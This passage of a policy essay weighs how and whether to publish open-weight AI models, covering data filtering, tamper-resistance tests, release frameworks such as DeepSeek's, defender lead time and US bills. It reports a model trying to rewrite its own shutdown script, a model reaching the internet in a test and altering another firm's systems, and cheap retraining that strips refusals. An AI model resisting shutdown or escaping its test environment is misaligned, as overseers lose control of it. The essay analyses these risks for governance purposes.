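The attack was simple and used a single dataset, so a more inventive attacker would probably do better. A more basic problem is that the developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. A test that stops at a fixed number of steps may therefore not show whether the defence would survive longer training. However, the study measured whether models gave useful answers to harmful requests, so it does not show that filtered models would recover missing scientific knowledge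 equally fast.

### Science, behaviour and hacking

Filtering looks most promising for specialised scientific knowledge. Details of how to modify a virus, for example, appear in a fairly small share of documents, and a model can't easily infer them from the rest of its training data. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering a whole scientific field works better than filtering a niche topic within it.

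Filtering training data is less reliable for preventing harmful behaviour than for removing specialised knowledge, because a model does not need rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Removing toxic text can also make it harder to train the model to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues retested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

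Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens from the training data made a model better at learning which questions to refuse, despite the worry that a model ignorant of dangerous biology won't recognise them. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

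It is still unclear whether filtering can limit hacking ability, and there are reasons to doubt it. Attack and defence rely on the same knowledge of software flaws, and much of the skill in both is ordinary programming, so removing it all would ruin the model for its most common commercial use. Missing facts may not be an attacker's main obstacle either, since gpt-oss failed most of its hacking tests because it planned poorly and misused tools. A developer worried about cyberattacks should therefore not expect filtering to make a capable coding model safe to publish.

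### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, much like the unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at using hazardous text, even when that text was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks in the study. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the summaries, every defence failed.

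How much this matters depends on who has the information. If a user can find it with a web search, the model may add little. But experts search better than novices and know which results to trust, and a model with knowledge of biology may have the same advantage over one without it. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models on complex real tasks. Until someone does, a developer should test a filtered model with a search tool and a folder of relevant papers, because a serious attacker would have both.

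The same weakness is useful for a hosted service, because the company could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted scientific database only for approved users.

### Whether a law could require built-in limits

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The table uses the paper's groups and adds what each one means for someone drafting a requirement.

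| Area | Unsolved problems | Consequence for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter well at scale and in many languages; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text | A developer could filter as required and still produce a dangerous model |
| Training methods | Unlearning that lasts; teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping a model from using harmful information it retrieves | No method is reliable enough to prescribe |
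| Tampering tests | Common benchmarks; which modifications to try; which attacks are redundant; how to test thousands of models | Two competent testers could reach different verdicts |
| Staged deployment | Whether outsiders can reconstruct a withheld part of a model; how to make split models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | Little direct effect on limits built into the weights |
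| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive modification; working out which model another came from; proving how a developer trained a model | A regulator can't confirm from a cryptographic proof what a large model learned from |

No developer could comply today with a law that required a published model to be unable to help with biological weapons whatever users did to it, because no known defence survives unlimited retraining. A law that only required developers to filter would be too easy to satisfy. OpenAI could have complied with it for gpt-oss, even though the halving had no clear effect.

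A workable rule would require filtering for a few named scientific subjects and evidence that it made a difference. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, ranks filtering among the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that have full access to the weights. A rule could combine the two. To claim compliance, a developer would have to show:

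- which abilities it tried to prevent, and how much text it removed for each;
- how a filtered model compares with an unfiltered one, using a small pair of models if a second full-size one would cost too much;
- how the released model's hazardous and general abilities change as retraining continues, with the data, number of steps and cost;
- how the model performs when testers supply relevant documents, both before and after retraining.

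A regulator could check much of this by repeating the retraining on the final weights and reading the filter's code, its list of terms and a sample of the removed documents. The comparison between small models would be weaker evidence, because a filter that works at one billion parameters may not work at a trillion.

The hardest claim to verify is that the developer trained the model only on the filtered data. A developer could show inspectors a clean dataset and train on another. In principle, a cryptographic proof of training could rule this out without revealing the data, but Casper and colleagues describe the computing required as prohibitive for large models. A less demanding precaution would be to deposit a digital fingerprint of the dataset with the regulator before training. Inspectors could then confirm that they were looking at the same files, but not that the developer had used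 only those files.

Developers publish far less than this. Casper and colleagues examined ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is similarly brief. Its section on filtering covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Requiring fuller disclosure would be a sensible first step, because it needs no new technology and would help explain why filtering works for some models and not for others.

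The duty would also have to begin before pretraining. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and by then the only real fix may be to train the model again. The duty should fall on whoever does the pretraining, since a company that adapts someone else's published model starts with whatever that model has already learned.

There is a strong argument against giving governments this power at all. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove historical events or political viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset also affects other developers' models without their knowledge. Filtering is harder to notice than refusal, because a refusal at least shows the user that something is off limits. A statute should therefore list the subjects to be filtered, limit them to technical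 knowledge of weapons, and require developers to publish the categories they filter. An agency would then need the legislature's approval to add a subject.

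## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

No known method makes a dangerous model safe to publish, so after testing, a developer must decide whether to publish the weights, limit the download to approved people, delay release, keep the model as a hosted service, or not deploy it at all. A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but it can't return to hosting only once it has published them.

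The choice should depend mainly on test results showing how dangerous the model becomes after a skilled team has adapted it and how well the hosted version's safeguards hold up.

| Choice | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The adapted version stays below the danger threshold, with a margin | Before release, a new method that uses up the margin |
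| Gate the download | Serious harm would take many copies, and researchers need the file | Signs that a single leaked copy could do serious harm |
| Delay | A test or a repair under way could change the result | The test ends, or the repair misses its deadline |
| Host only | The adapted version is dangerous, but the hosted safeguards hold | Better defences in society (towards publishing), or safeguards that fail (towards withdrawal) |
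| Do not deploy | Attackers get past the hosted safeguards cheaply, or the model evades its operators' control | Repairs that outside testers confirm |

Gated access to the weights is suitable when the main risk is a harm that needs many users, such as a flood of scam messages, because a few leaked copies add little. It is a poor choice for a model that could help one group make a virus, since one leaked copy would be enough. The sandbox that *Beyond the Binary* proposes is safer for such a model because it lets researchers work with the model without getting the weights. The developer could still let them examine the model's internal activity, which many safety researchers need.

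Delay needs a purpose. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety, and published gpt-oss the next month. Waiting deprives users of the model, so the developer should be able to name the result that might change its mind. As a rough rule, waiting is worthwhile if:

chance that more testing stops the release × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting

Suppose two more months of testing would cost users $20 million in lost benefits and have a 2% chance of revealing a danger that stops the release. Waiting is worthwhile if publishing the dangerous version would cause more than $1 billion of harm that would not have happened anyway. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but this comparison shows why a long delay without new tests or defences is hard to justify.

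### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release first point to work that requires the weights. Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers need its weights, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide. Auditors can test a developer's claims without its permission, using the same tools as an attacker. Scientists can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas those who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface will lose access when OpenAI retires it. Open weights do not let others fully reproduce the training, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges, because developers usually keep the data and training code private.

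Other users value open weights for privacy and local control. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and a clinic with an unreliable connection can run a small one offline. Speakers of a language that no large developer considers profitable can adapt a model themselves. A government or business with its own copy also avoids the risk that a foreign company or official will switch the service off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

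Publishing the weights also helps competition, because a small firm can build on someone else's expensive training run. If only a few companies can offer capable models, they set the prices and decide what everyone else may do with AI. Competition is one reason more than 230 organisations signed the 2026 letter against broad restrictions on open models.

The letter is good evidence that many businesses depend on these models and would suffer under a blanket ban, but weak evidence about whether any particular model is safe to publish. A company could sign it and still hold back a dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* also notes that developers may give models away to increase demand for their other products. This is a legitimate business strategy, but it doesn't show that the models are safe to release.

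Most figures for the economic benefits come from data on open software more broadly. The same paper cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, and a GitHub count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year. It reports finding few studies of advanced open-weight models themselves. Many of the GitHub projects could run on a model well behind the frontier, so the count is weak evidence of what society would lose if developers withheld only the most capable weights.

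Defenders have a stronger case for access to capable models. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in is the best example. Defenders who hold the weights can adapt a model to their own systems and keep working when a provider is offline or has suspended their account. Anyone who withholds a model for fear of attackers also has to consider the benefits defenders would lose.

Finally, supporters argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get a similar model. The US government took a related view in 2024, when the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. But the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act as their abilities grew. Its conclusion was about the models of 2024 and does not extend to an open model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos 5.

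### The case for withholding

A developer that wrongly keeps a safe model on its own servers can publish the weights later, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous model. This difference is a reason to withhold the weights when the evidence is poor, though not to withhold them forever.

Removable safeguards make the second mistake more likely. A model may behave well in a developer's tests, but attackers can train that behaviour out of it for a few hundred dollars. According to research cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they can get the safety-trained model to write the harmful examples for this retraining, so they may not have to collect any. The framework also cites evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Good behaviour in a large model is therefore especially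 poor evidence of what a modified copy could do.

The moral argument is about who bears the risk. The developer gains customers and reputation from releasing the weights, and users gain a free model. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attack gains nothing from the release and never agreed to the risk. People accept some risks that others impose on them, such as traffic, but they usually expect a public authority to set limits and someone to compensate the victims. An attacker with a private copy of the model may be impossible to find, and the developer may owe the victim nothing.

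Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held a version of this view for years. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the open models of the time carried limited risk, but that continuing to scale them up was very dangerous because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after an uncontrolled release. Anthropic sells hosted access and would benefit from rules that followed his advice, but his reasoning should still be judged on its merits, and the loss of control he described is real.

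刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Amodei more recently, on 30 November 2026, suggested considering a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a limit would give defenders more time before the next jump in ability, but if it applied only to closed laboratories, open-weight developers could catch up and the defenders' head start would shrink.

Supporters of withholding weights sometimes understate its drawbacks. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier weights, accept that withholding them concentrates power in fewer hands, that weights can leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect restriction to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, which is easier to defend than the claim that restriction would stop it.

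*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of how little one company's caution may achieve. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. That same month DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model, which by July scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined index of general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a model can be better at mathematics and worse at biology. But if R1 did have the same dangerous ability, people could avoid Anthropic's protections by using R1 instead.

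### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

A developer's estimate of how much risk a release adds depends on what it compares the model with. The fairest comparison is with models and tools that an attacker can use. An open model that is no better than a hosted one can still add risk, because the hosted model has filters and logs, and its provider can close an attacker's account. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that cost less than an estimated $14,000. An attacker with open weights of similar ability could pay far less to remove the refusals, and would only have to do it once.

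If a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months, publishing now mainly adds three months of risk. That is a reasonable argument for publishing as long as the rival's release doesn't depend on one's own. Otherwise, two developers can each justify publishing by pointing to the other, and both models come out even though neither developer would have published without expecting the other to.

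The harder objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose criminals with AI help carry out ten serious attacks a year. A rule allows any release that raises this number by no more than 15% compared with the models already available, and every new model raises it by 10%. Each one passes. After n releases, the number of attacks is:

10 × 1.1ⁿ

After eight releases it is 21.4, more than double the starting point, and no developer has broken the rule.

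Open models improved quickly in 2026. In the simulated company network, June's GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of 32 attack steps and July's K3 averaged 17. November's K3.1 Pro was comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to trusted organisations. A reviewer would have needed to keep the June baseline to see the full rise, because comparing each model only with the previous open one would have shown three separate advances.

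A fixed baseline would limit the total increase across releases. If the rule in the example also capped that increase at 50% above the first year's level, four releases would pass, at 14.6 attacks, and the fifth would fail, at 16.1. The developer of the fifth model could reasonably complain, since its model adds no more risk than the four before it and withholding it would not remove them. Marginal risk is the right measure of what that developer's own decision changes, but not the right measure for a rule that binds everyone, because the rule determines the whole series of releases.

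Regulators could remove some of the unfairness by raising the allowance when defences improve. Fixing a common class of software flaw, for example, might reduce the number of successful attacks enough to make room for the fifth model. Developers would then have a reason to pay for defence before they publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends something milder, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be. That is sensible, but a public body should do the review, because a single company can't assess the cumulative effect of its competitors' models very well.

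### Four schemes for deciding

*Beyond the Binary* recommends that government AI institutes develop thresholds from specific threats, with help from experts in fields such as biology, and that developers show that a model meets them. It sets no numerical thresholds itself. Most models could stay open. A model above the threshold with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

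Toh and Jain would give much more power to an independent body. It would rate each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety. Each rating is a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

Tier 1 is for learning, and its weights can be open. Tier 2 is for research and development, with open or gated weights depending on capability. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which vetted organisations could use but whose weights would not be publicly available to download. If a developer hasn't shown that its safeguards work, the body may move the system up a tier until the developer has done so.

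Taking the highest rating stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with good scores elsewhere, but it can also restrict harmless systems. Anything offered for operational use in aviation is at least Tier 3, so the developer of a small model that schedules aircraft maintenance could not release its weights, even if the model had no ability worth stealing. The airline should certainly test such a model, but withholding the weights would achieve little.

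The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves the release decision to the developer, which weighs what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society can absorb the harm. The first three factors create the danger, and the fourth determines how much is tolerable. A green rating allows full release. A yellow rating allows staged or restricted access, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates the weights further. A red rating suspends release.

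The framework reasonably takes into account the defences of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. A model may be tolerable in a country whose hospitals patch their computers within days and dangerous in one where patching takes a year. A developer should therefore judge the release by the weaker defences, or at least explain why it didn't.

### DeepSeek's policy

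DeepSeek's twelve-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on its website on 3 December 2026, is the only one of the four schemes written by a developer for its own releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek assesses hosting and publication separately, so a model approved for its website does not automatically qualify for download. The article lists four kinds of risk that the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

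For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

- L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures.
- L2 matches or beats that model but falls short of the leading closed ones. Publication requires an analysis of the model against red lines (outcomes the company treats as unacceptable), measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee.
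- L3 matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis confirms a safety margin below the red lines and the company records it internally.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The policy rates each risk separately, which is good because a model that is average overall can still be better at hacking than any other available model.

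Tests without guardrails are also useful. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its V4 models, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one for a downloaded copy, which comes without the filters.

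That result also bears on the framework Concordia wrote with Z.ai, which leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes the risk worse. A host's filters appear to have prevented some of this behaviour, and private users may not have any filters. One test of one model doesn't settle the matter, but DeepSeek was right to include the risk.

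Turning off the filters is a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Refusals trained into the weights can remain after a tester removes the filters. A DeepSeek model could therefore seem moderately capable with its filters off, then become much more capable after someone else worked on it for a month.

The policy relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. DeepSeek promises that each model card will state the risks it assessed and why it released the model, but it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for an L3 model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. But managers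 and product staff have an interest in launching, and outsiders can't check the margin without the full analysis. 刘 reasonably doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Giving the full analysis to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement would help, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

| Scheme | Threshold for open weights | Who decides | Default when in doubt |
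|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Tests against specific threats, with standards still to be written | Developer, using standards from public institutes | No release without credible evidence of safety |
| Toh and Jain | Highest of four ratings | Independent body | Provisionally one tier up |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Overall judgement of danger and society's defences | Developer | Lower thresholds and staged or restricted access |
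| DeepSeek's policy | Comparison with other models, then red lines | DeepSeek, with committee approval for L2 and L3 | L3 weights stay private; L2 depends on the committee |

### One model, four decisions

A hypothetical new model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but its other abilities are unremarkable. On a cyber test, it scores 55, compared with 40 for the strongest open-weight model and 70 for the best closed one. After a skilled team adapts it, it scores 72. It can work for hours without supervision. The red line is the ability to take over a well-defended network unaided. The model can't do this yet, but experts disagree about how close it is.

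*Beyond the Binary* would keep the weights off public download sites, because it requires the developer to show that publication is safe, and nobody can show that while the experts disagree. Verified researchers might receive the weights or use the model in a sandbox. The sandbox is the better choice here, because a leaked copy could be dangerous even if only one criminal group obtained it.

Under Toh and Jain's scheme, the model is almost certainly in Tier 3. The independent body might rate its capability at Tier 2, since it scores below the best closed model as shipped. But its ability to work unsupervised, with authority to act on other systems, supports a Tier 3 rating, and the highest rating determines the tier. Approved companies could use the model through a controlled service.

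The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* judges an open model by what a well-resourced actor could turn it into, so the relevant score is 72. The model's rating would probably be yellow. The developer could give it to vetted security partners first, then host it more widely, and postpone the decision on whether to release the weights. If further tests showed that the adapted version crossed the red line, the rating would change to red and the release would stop.

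Whether DeepSeek can release the weights depends on which score it uses. At 55 the model is L2, and the committee could approve publication after the required analysis and tests. At 72 it is L3, and the weights stay private unless the company can document a safety margin, which is difficult when its experts disagree. The policy could remove this ambiguity by adding a sentence that requires the comparison to use the adapted version.

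If the developer waits six months and a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75 in the meantime, DeepSeek's scheme would now rate the unreleased model L1 on either score, and standard procedures would apply. Toh and Jain's rating would stay the same unless the independent body changed its thresholds. The answer under *Beyond the Binary* would also stay the same. The other framework's answer would fall between these, because it counts both the small added risk and the cumulative trend.

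DeepSeek's result is sensible for the waiting model, because an attacker has little reason to choose it over a stronger free one. But L1 involves no red-line analysis. If the competitor was careless, its model may be over a red line, and every weaker model then gets an easier route to publication, including some that are also over the line. DeepSeek could fix this by limiting its open-weight reference to models that have passed a red-line analysis.

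### Making staged release more than a pause

Staged release means widening access step by step, with a check before each step. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. After its security partners evaluated the model, Z.ai opened broader API access, and it then published the weights.

For the imaginary cyber model, a useful sequence would be to give access first to outside testers, then to defenders, and then to the public through a hosted service. Testers show what an expert can get from the model, defenders find the flaws it can exploit, and public use shows how people try to misuse it. A stage works as a control only if its results can prevent the next one, so the developer should write down in advance which results would do so.

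The final step, publishing the weights, can't be reversed, whereas a developer that expands a hosted service from 1,000 users to a million can undo that decision within hours. Good results at the hosted stage are therefore not enough by themselves. They show how the model behaves with filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, none of which a downloaded copy will have, so the adapted version must pass testing separately.

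### How much time a delay gives defenders

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. It tested both on the same kinds of hacking task, including the simulated company network, and measured the gap by roughly how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now.

Later releases fit the estimate. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable on three simulated networks, came out about five months later, in November. The tests are limited because a simulated network is easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching, and because AISI tested K3.1 Pro as published. A version adapted by a skilled team might have caught up sooner. Closed developers also have models before they release them, so the gap between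 what closed and open-weight developers can build may be longer than the gap between release dates.

For defenders, the lag is the period in which they can use an ability through a hosted service before everyone can download it. A closed developer that never publishes its weights therefore buys about four to seven months, after which someone else's model offers much the same thing. An open developer that waits adds to this period only until a competitor publishes an equivalent:

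extra time for defenders = the shorter of the developer's own delay and the time until an equivalent open model appears

If Z.ai waits two weeks and no rival publishes first, defenders gain two weeks. If it waits six months but a rival publishes after three, defenders gain only three months. A joint delay by the leading open developers would last longer, but it would need an agreement they all trusted.

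Time alone protects nobody. By late May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. Clearing the other 1,499 would take the following rates, counting a month as 30 days:

| Time available | Fixes needed per day |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 107 |
| Four months | 12.5 |
| Seven months | 7.1 |

Even the slowest of these rates would be hard to keep up, because many maintainers are volunteers and each fix needs testing.

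(Correction: delete the sentence just above, which begins "Even the slowest of these rates"; its arithmetic is wrong and it makes no useful point. The paragraph should read: "Many maintainers are volunteers and each fix needs testing, so two weeks is far too short and even seven months would require a much faster pace than they had managed by May.")

A delay helps only if defenders have access to the model, or to one equally good, from the first day. They then have to search the most widely used software, sort real flaws from false alarms, write and test the fixes, and get users to install them. If the search takes two weeks, the sorting three, the fixes six and the installation another six, the whole process takes 17 weeks, or about four months, which only just fits within the shorter end of AISI's estimate. A two-week delay would end as the search finished, and could leave defenders worse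 off if the search produced a long list of unfixed flaws that then leaked.

Installation is easy to neglect because the developer doesn't control it. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. A hospital that hasn't updated may therefore be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

A developer could therefore base the end of a delay on repair progress as well as a date. It might publish the weights once maintainers have fixed 90% of the serious flaws that the model found in an agreed list of programs, and users have had 30 days to install the fixes. It could also set a deadline for a new decision, perhaps six months away, so that slow maintainers could not block release permanently. The developer should also help pay for the repairs, since it benefits if they are finished sooner.

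This reasoning applies much less to biology. Defenders cannot patch the human body in four months as they might patch software, and better vaccines or checks on DNA orders may take years to reach every country. If an adapted model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, a short delay would help defenders little, so the developer should keep the weights private until those defences exist.

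## Giving pre-release checks legal force

Any developer that tests its models voluntarily, including DeepSeek, can change its release policy at any time. Laws can make the checks compulsory, but they differ in how much power they give the authority that does the checking.

Disclosure is the weakest form, since the developer only has to publish its safety plan or test results and can release the model when it chooses. Voluntary testing lets officials test the model before release if the developer agrees. Under mandatory testing, the developer can't refuse, but a bad result doesn't stop the release. A power to block lets the authority forbid a particular release, though any model it doesn't forbid may go ahead. Under a licence requirement, no covered model may be released until the authority agrees.

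Testers can run late, so a drafter also has to decide what happens when they do.

| Legal form | What the developer must do | If the authority misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a plan or test results | Nothing changes, since no decision is pending |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may give testers access | The developer can release |
| Mandatory testing | Submit the model | The developer can release, unless the law makes it wait for the report |
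| Power to block | Release only if the authority has not forbidden it | The developer can release |
| Licence | Wait for permission | The release waits, unless the law treats silence as consent |

If a licence is granted automatically when the authority doesn't respond in time, the authority only has a power to block release. This may be acceptable for a hosted service, because an authority that finishes its tests a month late can still order the provider to stop the service. But if a model's weights have already been published, a late order can't retrieve the copies.

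OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would leave the release decision with the developer. According to the provision-by-provision review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), testing would be mandatory, but the tester could not block a release, and a developer could ship if the tester missed its deadline. That rule is reasonable for a hosted service like ChatGPT but poor for the next open-weight gpt-oss model, because Congress could make the check meaningless just by underfunding the tester.

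Most existing American law in this area requires disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one, along with a report on each new frontier model. Developers may release the report on the same day as the model, so if they publish the weights, the first downloads may finish before outsiders have read the report.

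### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a voluntary testing scheme. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". By the same date, agencies were also to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose partners for early access.

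The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. This suits a model like Mythos 5, which went to selected organisations, but works badly for a model whose weights are posted for everyone at once, because there is no partner release to count back from. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so the scheme would miss a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

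If officials don't finish within 30 days, the developer can go ahead because it doesn't need their approval. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

In practice the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic showed the government its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but Commerce still imposed export controls on it ten days after the order. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organisations. Developers therefore face voluntary tests backed by an improvised power to block models, with no published standard or deadline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model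 disappear* accepted that licensing might be necessary but objected to imposing it without a statute written for the purpose.

The White House has since added a second voluntary arrangement. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment had no firm dates until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies now have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies are not legally required to meet any of these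 dates.

### The reported exemption for open weights

The White House invited AI companies to review the finished framework at the beginning of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Two days later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks the exclusion also covers Chinese open models, but outsiders cannot check this without the text.

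The administration's reasons are not public either. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models and argued that open models help competition. The government had accepted a similar argument before. When Commerce left published weights out of its January 2025 export rule, it explained that their economic and social benefits "currently" outweighed their risks, as Gomes recounts. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and Commerce's wording left room for a later review.

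A more practical reason is that testing an open model's safeguards seems pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, and nobody concludes that closed models shouldn't have any. This reply is incomplete, because the developer of a closed model can shut the user's account. A better reply is that a review can test an adapted version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the decision to release the weights can depend on the result.

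MacCarthy's example from Meta is more persuasive. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, the government would not review the successor before release because Meta intends to give up control of it. A developer worried about the review could even publish a model's weights to avoid it.

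### Four bills in Congress

Four bills in Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its terms. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from July, and Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act both appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act.

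| Bill | Does release include publishing weights? | Who decides | Standard | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, it covers open-source release | The Energy Department tests | Taking part and handing over materials | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in the July text | The developer, checked by independent organisations; the government can block | July text: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. Revised: no binding federal safety standards | Power to block |
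| MONITOR Act | Probably, since release needs approval | A Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent organisations' checks | The regulator's evaluations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably, since it covers external deployment | The Commerce Secretary, after government tests | Safety standards set by the government | Power to block; liability for harm to third parties |

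The Risk Evaluation Act resembles a licensing scheme in that it bans deployment by any developer that isn't complying. Complying means joining the testing programme and supplying code, data and weights on request. Biometric Update mentions no score that a model has to reach, so a developer could apparently hand everything over, learn that its model was dangerous, and still publish it. A developer that had supplied everything would also be complying even if the Energy Department's tests ran late.

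The bill's daily fine also works poorly for weights. The operator of an unlawful hosted service breaks the ban every day the service runs, so after 30 days it owes at least $30 million. A developer can publish a file in an afternoon, and if a court counted only that day, the minimum fine would be $1 million, trivial for a company able to train such a model. If the court counted every day the file stayed on the developer's page, deleting the page would stop the fine from growing while copies stayed in use. A drafter should set a separate penalty for unlawful publication, perhaps a share of worldwide turnover.

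The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats weights more carefully. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which clearly covers a download. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had hosted a model safely for a year would therefore have to reassess that risk before publishing the weights.

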